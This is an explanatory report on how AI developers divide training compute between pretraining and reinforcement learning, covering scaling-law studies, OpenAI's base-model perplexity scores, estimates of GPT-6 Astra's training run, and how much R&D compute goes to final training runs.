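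METR (2026) describes two ways to reduce the curve of score against spending to one number. An evaluator can report the score at which more spending stops helping, or the lowest cost of reaching a chosen score. The first shows what a model can do for someone with plenty of money, and Epoch AI uses the second to measure falling costs. Neither always works, because some models are still improving at the largest budget tested and others never reach the chosen score. If the score is still rising, comparing it with training compute gives only a lower limit on what that compute produced.

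## What is the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning?

Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to divide a pretraining budget between parameters and text. Nobody has published an equally well-tested rule for dividing a training budget between pretraining and RL. The public research consists of experiments on fairly small models, one mathematical model and a rough cost calculation. All of it gives pretraining at least as much compute as RL, but the results conflict on whether RL's share should keep rising as budgets grow.

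### How performance grows with RL compute

Pretraining loss falls along a power law, but the gains from RL have a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested their models every 100 steps of RL on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. When they plotted the share of right answers against the logarithm of compute, the points followed an S-shaped curve:

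R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling, which the score approaches as RL compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. In an invented example, a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
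|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.4% | |
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

If B were 2, nearly the whole rise would come between 1,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, about 15% of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero's. They successfully predicted the longest run's results from results at smaller amounts of compute.

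The formula separates how quickly a training method improves a model from the method's ceiling, which is the best performance it can reach. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods had lower ceilings than others, while many details, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed the speed. A developer that compares methods in short runs could therefore pick a fast one with a low ceiling.

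*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers this study, reports that using a larger model helped most. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters outperformed a dense model with 8 billion while using a sixth as much RL compute. The comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model, which a developer choosing a split would have to count.

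The ceiling is hard to measure because the curve flattens only late in a very long run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line on the same logarithmic scale and reports that both fit almost perfectly. Both also predicted maths results reliably at up to twice the compute used in the fit, but predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. Ord's slope of about 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute could come from the middle of an S-curve, in which case it can't be used to estimate the ceiling.

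### How the slopes determine the split

A simple calculation shows what a developer would need to know. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds p points to a score, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds r points:

score = constant + p × log₁₀(pretraining compute) + r × log₁₀(RL compute)

The gain from one extra FLOP is then proportional to p / (pretraining compute) in pretraining and r / (RL compute) in RL. At the best split these are equal. Otherwise the developer could raise the score by moving compute from one stage to the other. So

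RL compute / pretraining compute = r / p

If p is 20 and r is 10, RL should get half as much compute as pretraining, or a third of the total. The size of the budget does not appear in the result, so the best share changes with the budget only if the slopes change. Other splits of the same budget would score lower by these amounts:

| RL's share of compute | Points below the best split |
|---|---|
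| 1% | 11.8 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 33% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 80% | 6.7 |

In this example, a developer that gives RL only 1% of training compute loses a lot, but any share from 20% to 50% scores less than a point below the optimum. Moving away from the old 1% share therefore mattered much more than finding the exact optimum.

Epoch AI's estimate that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute would make r at least as large as p. By this rule, RL should then get at least half of the compute. But Epoch AI was describing a time when RL was still tiny, and r changes along an S-curve. Differentiating the formula gives

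r = 2.3 × B × (share of the total gain already made) × (points left to gain)

In the invented example, r falls from 23 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10,000 GPU-hours to about 8 at 100,000. So RL's best share could rise while the model is on the steep part of the curve and fall as it nears the ceiling.

The calculation also assumes that pretraining and RL contribute independently to the score. If pretraining also makes RL more effective, as experiments with chess suggest, pretraining should get more compute than its direct effect on the score would justify.

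### A joint law from chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by Jingyan Shen and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to measure the best split. They used chess because small models can learn it, a program can check every move, and they could repeat the whole training process many times.

They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, in place of a chain of thought in words. In the RL stage, the models attempted puzzles with one correct solution and earned a reward only if every move was right. The team ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

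For each model size and total budget, the study compared models with more pretraining and less RL against models with less pretraining and more RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, extra RL could not make up for a weaker starting model. At large budgets, further pretraining helped less, and RL became the better use of additional compute.

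Shen and colleagues then fitted a law that covers both stages:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term adjusts the score for more or less RL than that, and g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

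Pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL and makes further RL more effective. The first effect was very regular. At 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The second effect was noisier. Ten times as much pretraining text added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, depending on which model size the team left out of the fit. Ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

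The team used this law to estimate the results of training runs they hadn't done, searching about 400 splits at each of 260 budgets for 13 model sizes. In the best split, RL's share of compute rose from about 20% at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model performed best to about 28% at budgets where a 680-million-parameter model did.

This rise is much gentler than the one from 5% to 32%, probably because the model could grow. A 20-million-parameter model has little room to improve through more pretraining, so extra compute soon helps more in RL. A developer that can enlarge its model as its budget grows has more reason to keep putting compute into pretraining. Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted score changed very little near the best split, as in the table above, so the difference between 20% and 28% matters less in practice than it appears to.

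Shen and colleagues also found this relationship between pretraining and RL outside chess. They saved a 1-billion-parameter language model at 14 points during pretraining on mostly mathematical text, then ran RL from those versions. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and versions pretrained on more text improved faster. The study did not work out the best split for maths.

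The *Composer 2 Technical Report* extends the pattern to a larger model and to programming. In Cursor's test with Qwen3-Coder-30B, lower loss on code before RL went with higher rewards after it. But Cursor held RL constant instead of shifting compute between RL and pretraining, so the result supports using some compute for further pretraining before RL but can't show how much.

### Does RL teach new skills or sharpen old ones?

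The best split also depends on how the developer measures success. The chess figures use pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. RL did much less to improve pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. It raised pass@16 for the 20-million-parameter model, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for larger models and fell slightly for some. More pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

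A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts (its pass@1) has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (its pass@16). If RL raises pass@1 by 40 points, to 50%, pass@16 rises by only about 19 points. If the model never solves the problem, RL has to produce a new ability to raise either score.

Some researchers conclude that RL mostly sharpens a model, making it choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with four RL-trained versions of them. On maths problems, each RL version's most likely token differed from its base model's at only 1–4% of positions, mostly where the base model's prediction was uncertain. At these positions, the RL version's top token was almost always among the base model's top five.

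They also replaced the base model's token with the RL version's choice wherever the two disagreed, and the base model then matched the RL version's accuracy exactly. This is weaker evidence than it appears because both models always picked their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the RL version's answer. A small share of changed tokens can also matter a lot, since 2% of a 10,000-token answer is 200 tokens.

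Akgül and colleagues gave a better argument for sharpening by matching or beating the RL versions without RL. They had the base model attempt a few dozen problems, then trained it, at the points where it was unsure, to favour the tokens that led to right answers. This took minutes on one GPU and cost about a thousandth as much as RL. If this method worked for leading models, developers would need far less compute after pretraining. So far the evidence comes from maths and from public models with at most 32 billion parameters.

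Shen and colleagues found that RL produced both sharpening and discovery in chess. On easy puzzles, it mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from less than a 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 barely changed. The models also learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

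Cursor reported a more favourable result for RL. Composer 2's average score and best score out of several attempts on held-out coding tasks both rose throughout RL. Cursor concludes that the model learned to solve problems it previously could not solve even with repeated attempts. Cursor's RL run was far larger than the academic ones, and its tasks let the model run code and react to the results. Either difference might explain why its results don't match the chess experiments, but Cursor has not published a test that separates their effects.

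If RL mostly sharpens abilities the model gained in pretraining, a developer should put more compute into pretraining, but if RL also teaches new skills, it should get a larger share. The best split may also depend on the product. Someone who asks a chatbot one question benefits from a higher pass@1, while a company that generates many programs and keeps the one that passes its tests cares more about pass@16.

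### When fine-tuning competes with RL

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, reached a different conclusion about large budgets. Instead of training language models, they built a mathematical model simple enough to solve approximately with equations. It has three stages:

1. In pretraining, a simple network learns which parts of the data carry useful information.
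2. In fine-tuning, a second network makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and receives a label for each one. Some labels are wrong.
3. In RL, the second network makes the same kind of decisions but gets a reward only if every decision in the series is right.

RL starts slowly because early successes are rare. If a network must get six decisions right to earn a reward and has a 50% chance on each, only 1 attempt in 64 succeeds. At 80% per decision, about 1 in 4 does. Fine-tuning gets the network past this slow start. The same effect appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model. Without fine-tuning, its reward stayed near zero at first, while fine-tuned versions improved quickly.

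The best split of compute across pretraining, fine-tuning and RL gave pretraining the largest share at every budget. RL's share first rose with the budget and then fell. More fine-tuning raised the score that RL eventually reached, so at larger budgets it was worth fine-tuning for longer before starting RL.

The chess experiments could not have shown this effect, because Shen and colleagues used the same fine-tuning for every model and traded off RL compute only against pretraining compute. Both results may therefore be right, since RL's share can rise relative to pretraining while falling relative to fine-tuning.

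In the mathematical model, the best split depended heavily on label quality. With perfect labels, fine-tuning was the best use of compute after pretraining, but the best share for RL grew as more labels were wrong. This may help explain why Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra needed so little RL, since their developers could fine-tune them on reasoning from other companies' models. The developer of the strongest model can't do the same because it has no better model to copy.

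Patel and colleagues treat labels as free, which understates the cost of fine-tuning. Good worked solutions to hard problems can be expensive or impossible to obtain, while RL needs only a way to check the answer. Their model also uses single-layer networks and keeps what the networks learned in pretraining fixed during later stages. It can show how a falling RL share might arise, but it can't predict the budget at which a language model's RL share would start to fall.

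### Adding the cost of serving

All these calculations stop when training ends, but a developer also pays to run the model for its users. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and previously worked on AI chips at Google, included that cost in a lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. (Dwarkesh Patel is an investor in MatX.)

Pope starts from a rule of thumb. When one cost falls as another rises, their total is often lowest where the two are about equal. He therefore sets the costs of pretraining, RL and serving equal. With N active parameters, and with chips generating text at about 30% of their pretraining efficiency, the costs are roughly:

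pretraining: 6 × N × (pretraining tokens)

RL: 2 to 6 × N × (RL tokens) / 0.3

serving: 2 × N × (tokens written for users) / 0.3

The RL factor is 2 if the developer only generates the rollouts and up to 6 if it trains on all of them. Counting generation and training separately, as in the earlier formula for RL, would raise the upper figure to 8. N appears in all three lines and cancels out. Setting the three compute totals equal gives about 0.9 tokens written for users, and 0.3 to 0.9 RL tokens, for each pretraining token. Pope treats all three as roughly equal, given how uncertain the inputs are.

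He then estimates that a leading model generating 50 million tokens per second for two months would produce about 260 trillion tokens, which he rounds to 200 trillion. The developer should therefore pretrain it on about 200 trillion tokens as well. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, that is 100 times the 2 trillion tokens given by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

Every extra parameter adds to the compute needed for each RL rollout and each answer to a user. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 200 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The larger model should have a lower loss, but generating each token would take ten times as much compute.

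Pope says he is guessing at the traffic and the model size. The usual rule is 20 training tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3, whose figures are public, trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, but only 22 per parameter if all of its parameters are counted. So the degree of overtraining in a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on which parameters one counts.

Serving may be the main cause of the overtraining, although the podcast's heading for this part of the lecture attributes it to RL. In the chess experiments, which included RL but not serving, the best amount of pretraining text stayed close to the ordinary pretraining optimum.

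Pope's equal split between pretraining and RL is also less certain than his argument for small models. Two costs are equal when their total is at its minimum only if one falls as fast as the other rises. If one falls in proportion to 1/x and the other grows in proportion to x², the first is twice the second at the minimum. Pope acknowledges that AI companies know more than he does about whether extra RL or extra pretraining is more productive. He uses an equal split as a default because he lacks that information.

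Equal spending would also not mean equal FLOP. If RL runs at 30% of pretraining's efficiency, spending half of the training budget on RL gives it only about 23% of the training FLOP. That is within the 20–28% range from chess, but the two calculations have so little in common that the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

### Why these results don't fix the split for a frontier model

The largest pretraining budget in the chess experiments was about a fifty-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's. The joint law was also less accurate when the researchers used it to predict a larger model than those in the fit. Its typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points when they left out each of the three smaller sizes in turn, but 4.8 points when they left out the largest model, which had 680 million parameters. A frontier developer would need to extrapolate to much larger models than that.

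Chess also requires almost no knowledge of the world, whereas a general-purpose model has to know facts, write well and follow instructions. Early reasoning training barely improved some kinds of writing. By the r / p rule, a task that RL doesn't improve should get no RL, while a coding task might justify a large share. The best split for a general model depends on how much its developer values each kind of work.

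The return on RL also depends on how the developer runs it. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that results depend on how well the problem set suits the base model, as well as on total compute. It recommends using more problems when the budget allows few training steps, and more rollouts per problem when the budget allows many. A developer that improves these choices gets more from each unit of RL compute, which can change the best split even if the budget stays the same.

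In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided fixed RL budgets between generating attempts, grading them and updating the model. With simple automatic grading, rewards were highest when about 72% of the compute went to updates. With a second model as the grader, the best share for updates was about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the budget. The best split also changed with model size and the test used to judge the model. Wilhelm and Kao used small models and few repeated runs, and do not claim a general rule.

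Shen and colleagues also measured compute in FLOP, but a company with a fixed number of chips and a deadline has to divide GPU-hours. If each FLOP of RL takes five times as much chip-time as one of pretraining, an RL run that uses 28% of the GPU-hours accounts for only about 7% of the FLOP.

Developers report shares ranging from a few per cent to 85%, but these choices don't show which split is best either, because no frontier developer has published results for different splits of the same total budget.

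## Did pretraining start to grow again after GPT-5?

Pretraining probably started to grow again at OpenAI after GPT-5. The company's base models got better at predicting text in 2026, after almost three years in which only GPT-4.5 stood out. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its largest training run so far. It has not published a FLOP figure for any of these models, so the evidence consists of prediction scores and chip counts.

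### Two forecasts from 2025

In May 2025, Epoch AI asked how long RL compute could keep growing at the pace OpenAI had set between o1 and o3, tenfold in four months. It estimated that R1's reasoning training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and that the largest training runs used over 10²⁶. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably catch up with the largest runs by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

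A short calculation gives a similar date. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows 1,000-fold in a year. The compute of the largest runs grows fourfold a year, so RL gains on them by a factor of 250 a year. RL starts about 170 times behind, so it catches up in 11 months, around the end of 2025. DeepSeek's later disclosures imply a much lower figure for R1-Zero, 0.6–1.6 × 10²² FLOP. From there, catching up takes 19 to 21 months, until the second half of 2026.

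The second forecast came in September 2025, when Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI reasoned that post-training would soon take up too much of the budget to expand cheaply, and that its rapid growth could not last much more than a year.

OpenAI would also have more chips. Training runs had grown slowly since GPT-4, but companies had kept building data centres, so developers' computing capacity had grown faster than their runs. Altman had said OpenAI would bring "well over 1 million GPUs" online by the end of 2025, though Epoch AI expected that number to include older chips.

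Epoch AI acknowledged that its forecast could be wrong if good pretraining text or RL environments ran short. It also left open whether the extra compute would go to pretraining or RL, so the forecast could come true without any growth in pretraining.

### Did reinforcement learning catch up?

If xAI's claim about Grok 4 is accurate, the model's RL compute matched its pretraining compute two months after the first forecast, sooner than Epoch AI's reasoning implied. DeepSeek's RL compute was still far below its pretraining compute in December 2025. Cursor's RL compute exceeded pretraining compute in 2026, but other companies had pretrained its base models.

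Testing the other half of the forecast, that growth in RL compute would then slow to about fourfold a year, requires RL totals for two models from the same developer, both trained after RL caught up. The closest available figures are Cursor's. The compute it added to its base model rose 1.9-fold in the two months between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, compared with about 1.3-fold at the forecast rate. But the 1.9-fold increase includes continued pretraining, and Cursor's training runs are probably far smaller than the largest ones, so its compute has room to grow faster. The May forecast can't be judged until a leading developer publishes its RL compute for two successive models.

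### OpenAI's perplexity scores

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its chart of how well its base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The date comes from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

The chart uses log-perplexity, which is another name for pretraining loss. Perplexity itself is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between two equally likely ones. The table converts the scores that OpenAI gives in its text, assuming natural logarithms:

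| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

As Mowshowitz reads the chart, the flat stretch that began with GPT-4 in 2023 lasted until GPT-5.2 in December 2025. He sees a huge drop in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further drop to an unreleased OpenAI model.

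The first part of that improvement only made up for an earlier decline, since GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which had come out 14 months earlier. OpenAI's released base models therefore clearly surpassed GPT-4.5 only after April 2026. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 "Spud," AI Model Moats* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Brockman called GPT-5.5 "a beginning point" for a new series.

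OpenAI attributes the faster improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the research. It does not say how much came from research and how much from compute.

### Why equal loss does not mean equal compute

Two base models with the same loss may have used very different amounts of compute, because better data and training methods reduce the compute needed. Suppose, for illustration, that these improvements halve the compute needed for a given loss every year. GPT-5.2 came out 33 months after GPT-4, so it would have needed only about 15% of GPT-4's compute to reach the same loss.

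Making the model smaller has the opposite effect. In the equation Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, loss includes one penalty for limited parameters and another for limited training data. Suppose the two penalties start out equal, and each is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters or the amount of data. A model with a quarter of the parameters then needs 14 times as much text to reach the same loss, which takes about 3.6 times the compute.

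Both effects probably apply to OpenAI's models after GPT-4.5, so the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 doesn't show that pretraining compute stayed the same. GPT-5.5 may have matched GPT-4.5 with less compute, because OpenAI had over a year to improve its methods.

A fall in loss is also hard to convert into a compute figure, because OpenAI doesn't know the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The next table shows how much compute it would take to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 without any improvement in methods. It assumes that the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute to the power of 0.15, an exponent chosen for illustration.

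| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.76 | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 0.61 to 0.46 | 7 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | 82 times |

Better methods would lower all three figures. The scores are good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved, but they can't show how much compute OpenAI spent on the improvement.

### How reliable are the scores?

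With GPT-4o, OpenAI introduced a larger vocabulary for its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. This change could distort the comparison with GPT-4.

Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and the new one splits it into 270. A model that uses the old tokenizer and has a loss of 0.91 per token has a total loss of 273 on the file. An equally good model that uses the new tokenizer has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its loss per token is higher, at about 1.01. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, some of the apparent lack of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could come from the tokenizer. The improvement during 2026 would remain, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

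Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens avoids the problem. Both models in the example score 0.39 bits per byte. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, as suggesting that developers may need this measure to compare their models.

The test text is another weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data, so the scores may depend on what is in it. The data is all code, and a developer can improve its score by making code a larger share of the training text, without using more compute. Pachocki concedes that code was a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI had trained them on, and says he chose it because OpenAI relies most on code scores.

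Mowshowitz doubts Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but considers it possible. GPT-4.5 gives some reason to trust the chart, because it had the best score of its period and probably used the most compute.

Because the scores leave out post-training, they can't help to test the May 2025 forecast about RL.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

Pachocki published the scores to support his proposal that AI developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not train models beyond it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible condition for going further is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After meeting the condition, developers would set the next limit.

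He argues that perplexity will remain useful longer than benchmarks, which soon become too easy. He also expects new abilities to appear as perplexity falls, though nobody can predict which ones. OpenAI's model began producing major results in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68–0.70. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not propose a first limit or a date.

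The link between perplexity and particular abilities is less certain than this suggests. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once, so the jump in mathematics need not have come from lower perplexity. More RL on mathematics could have contributed. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers also object that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate.

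Developers can compare scores, at least when they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a score of 0.819, which Suleyman described as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two scores are directly comparable. Most developers have neither OpenAI's tokenizer nor access to the test set. Anthropic had not published its scores when Mowshowitz wrote, and he thinks securities law may prevent it from publishing them soon after its stock-market listing.

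A limit on perplexity would account for gains in compute efficiency that a limit on FLOP would miss. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, argues that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from such gains. But a developer that had reached the perplexity limit could still use all its chips for RL, so Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover post-training.

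### How large was GPT-6 Astra's training run?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't give the amount of compute used for each. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described the model's training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), Brockman said it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

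Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number and said the hardware was Grace Blackwell NVLink72. He almost certainly meant 100,000 GPUs, though PC Gamer took him to mean 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks.

A FLOP estimate also requires the length of the run. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without naming a source, so the following estimate is only an illustration:

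| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 120 |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP per second, per GPU | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Average utilisation | 20% | 40% |
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The low case assumes that OpenAI used half the chip-time for pretraining, at 30% utilisation, and half for RL, at 10%. The high case assumes that nearly all the chip-time went to pretraining, at 40% utilisation, the top of Epoch AI's 30–40% range for large runs. If OpenAI did most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, the estimates could be up to twice as high.

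GPT-4.5's training run probably used 0.9–7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a midpoint of about 2.5 × 10²⁶. This range overlaps with Astra's, but most of Astra's is higher. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year, puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the bottom of Astra's range.

Comparing chip-time avoids guessing the utilisation and depends less on the length of the run. One of Astra's GPUs has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so 100,000 of them provide the equivalent of 6 million H100-hours a day. At that rate, Astra's run would have passed the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5 (185 million H100-hours) after 31 days and the high estimate (396 million) after 66 days.

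The calculation and OpenAI's statement that this was its largest run make it very likely that Epoch AI's September 2025 forecast was right. Epoch AI does not appear to have published its own estimate, which would be a useful check, but it has scored Astra's performance. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

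Epoch AI also thought training compute would probably return to its earlier growth trend, but the evidence for this is weaker. At fourfold a year, compute should have grown eightfold in the 18 months between GPT-4.5 and Astra. The illustrative estimate gives growth of 1.5 to 4 times from GPT-4.5's midpoint, and only the most favourable 8-bit case would reach eightfold. Under OpenAI's old convention of 100 times more compute per generation, GPT-6 would have needed around 10²⁹ FLOP. Astra used up to 10²⁷ FLOP, about the amount expected for GPT-5 under that convention.

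It is less certain that Astra's pretraining was larger than GPT-4.5's. In the low case, pretraining used 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely more than the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5's entire run. If OpenAI used more than half the chip-time for RL, pretraining could have been smaller than GPT-4.5's. Brockman also said that "so much" of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, but he didn't say how much of that was part of the training run.

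Pretraining is much more likely to have grown relative to GPT-5. Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, eight and five times GPT-5's launch prices, which suggests a larger model. Prices are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the improvement in OpenAI's base models.

### Why the growth came in 2026

One explanation is that OpenAI lacked the hardware to serve a larger model cheaply. A model is cheaper to run when its parameters fit in the memory of a single group of chips connected closely enough to work as one machine. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts that memory at 0.6–1.4 terabytes for Nvidia's older eight-chip servers and 14–20 terabytes for its newer 72-chip racks. A model with 4 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 4 terabytes, so it fits easily in one of the newer racks but would need several of the older servers.

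Nesov expected OpenAI to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough of these racks, in mid to late 2026. Astra came out in September 2026, after training on the same type of rack, so his timing was about right. *AI in 2025* similarly attributes the preference for smaller models in 2025 to the cost and hardware requirements of serving large ones, not to a failure of the scaling laws.

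OpenAI could soon have the chips for a larger run. Huang said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor, though Infobae notes that he gave no date for the training. If these GPUs were of the same type and ran for the same length of time at the same utilisation, they would provide 1.6–4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Memory could still limit the model's size. Nesov expects that Nvidia hardware won't allow a jump to around 30 trillion parameters until late 2028, though Google's own chips might allow one sooner.

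## What does a training-compute figure leave out, and how well does it predict capability?

A training-compute figure covers only the final run that produced a released model. At the three companies for which estimates exist, final runs accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of spending on research and development compute. The figure also predicts capability only loosely, because two models trained with about the same compute can differ in capability by as much as a year of progress at the frontier.

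### Experiments and discarded models

Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated how much of developers' compute spending goes to this work. Its figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, draw on the R&D compute spending they disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Its OpenAI figure comes from press reports about documents the company showed to investors.

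| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10 |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8 |

None of the companies published the cost of its final runs, so Epoch AI estimated it. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch started from the training compute of each company's released models, allowing one quarter between spending and release. It converted the FLOP to dollars using a range of utilisation rates and rental prices, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from those ranges. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's most expensive model of the period, it estimated the cost from the size of the cluster and the length of the run.

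The estimated share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs has a different weakness for each company. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. If the period was four years, the full research cost was $4 billion, total R&D compute spending was $7 billion, and the share for final runs falls to about 7%.

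MiniMax's high share depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's 12.3%. The 12.2% is a lower limit, because the R&D total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only the computing services it bought from other companies, not research on its own hardware, so its true share is probably lower.

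All three shares measure money. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose final runs take 10% of the spending at 30% utilisation and everything else runs at 15%. Final runs then account for 18% of the FLOP:

(10 × 30) / (10 × 30 + 90 × 15) ≈ 0.18

The experiments are also hard to assign to particular models. The 9.6% covers all the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year, and some of that year's research will have contributed to later models or to no model at all.

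A company behind the leaders can copy methods that already work, so it should need fewer experiments. Epoch AI expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction if Hailuo is included, but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. If the prediction is right, a follower could release a model with the same training compute as a leader's after spending far less on R&D.

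### Compute spent on other models

Developers often train a model partly on text generated by a larger model. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training-compute total should include the compute used to train the larger one, but does not answer the question.

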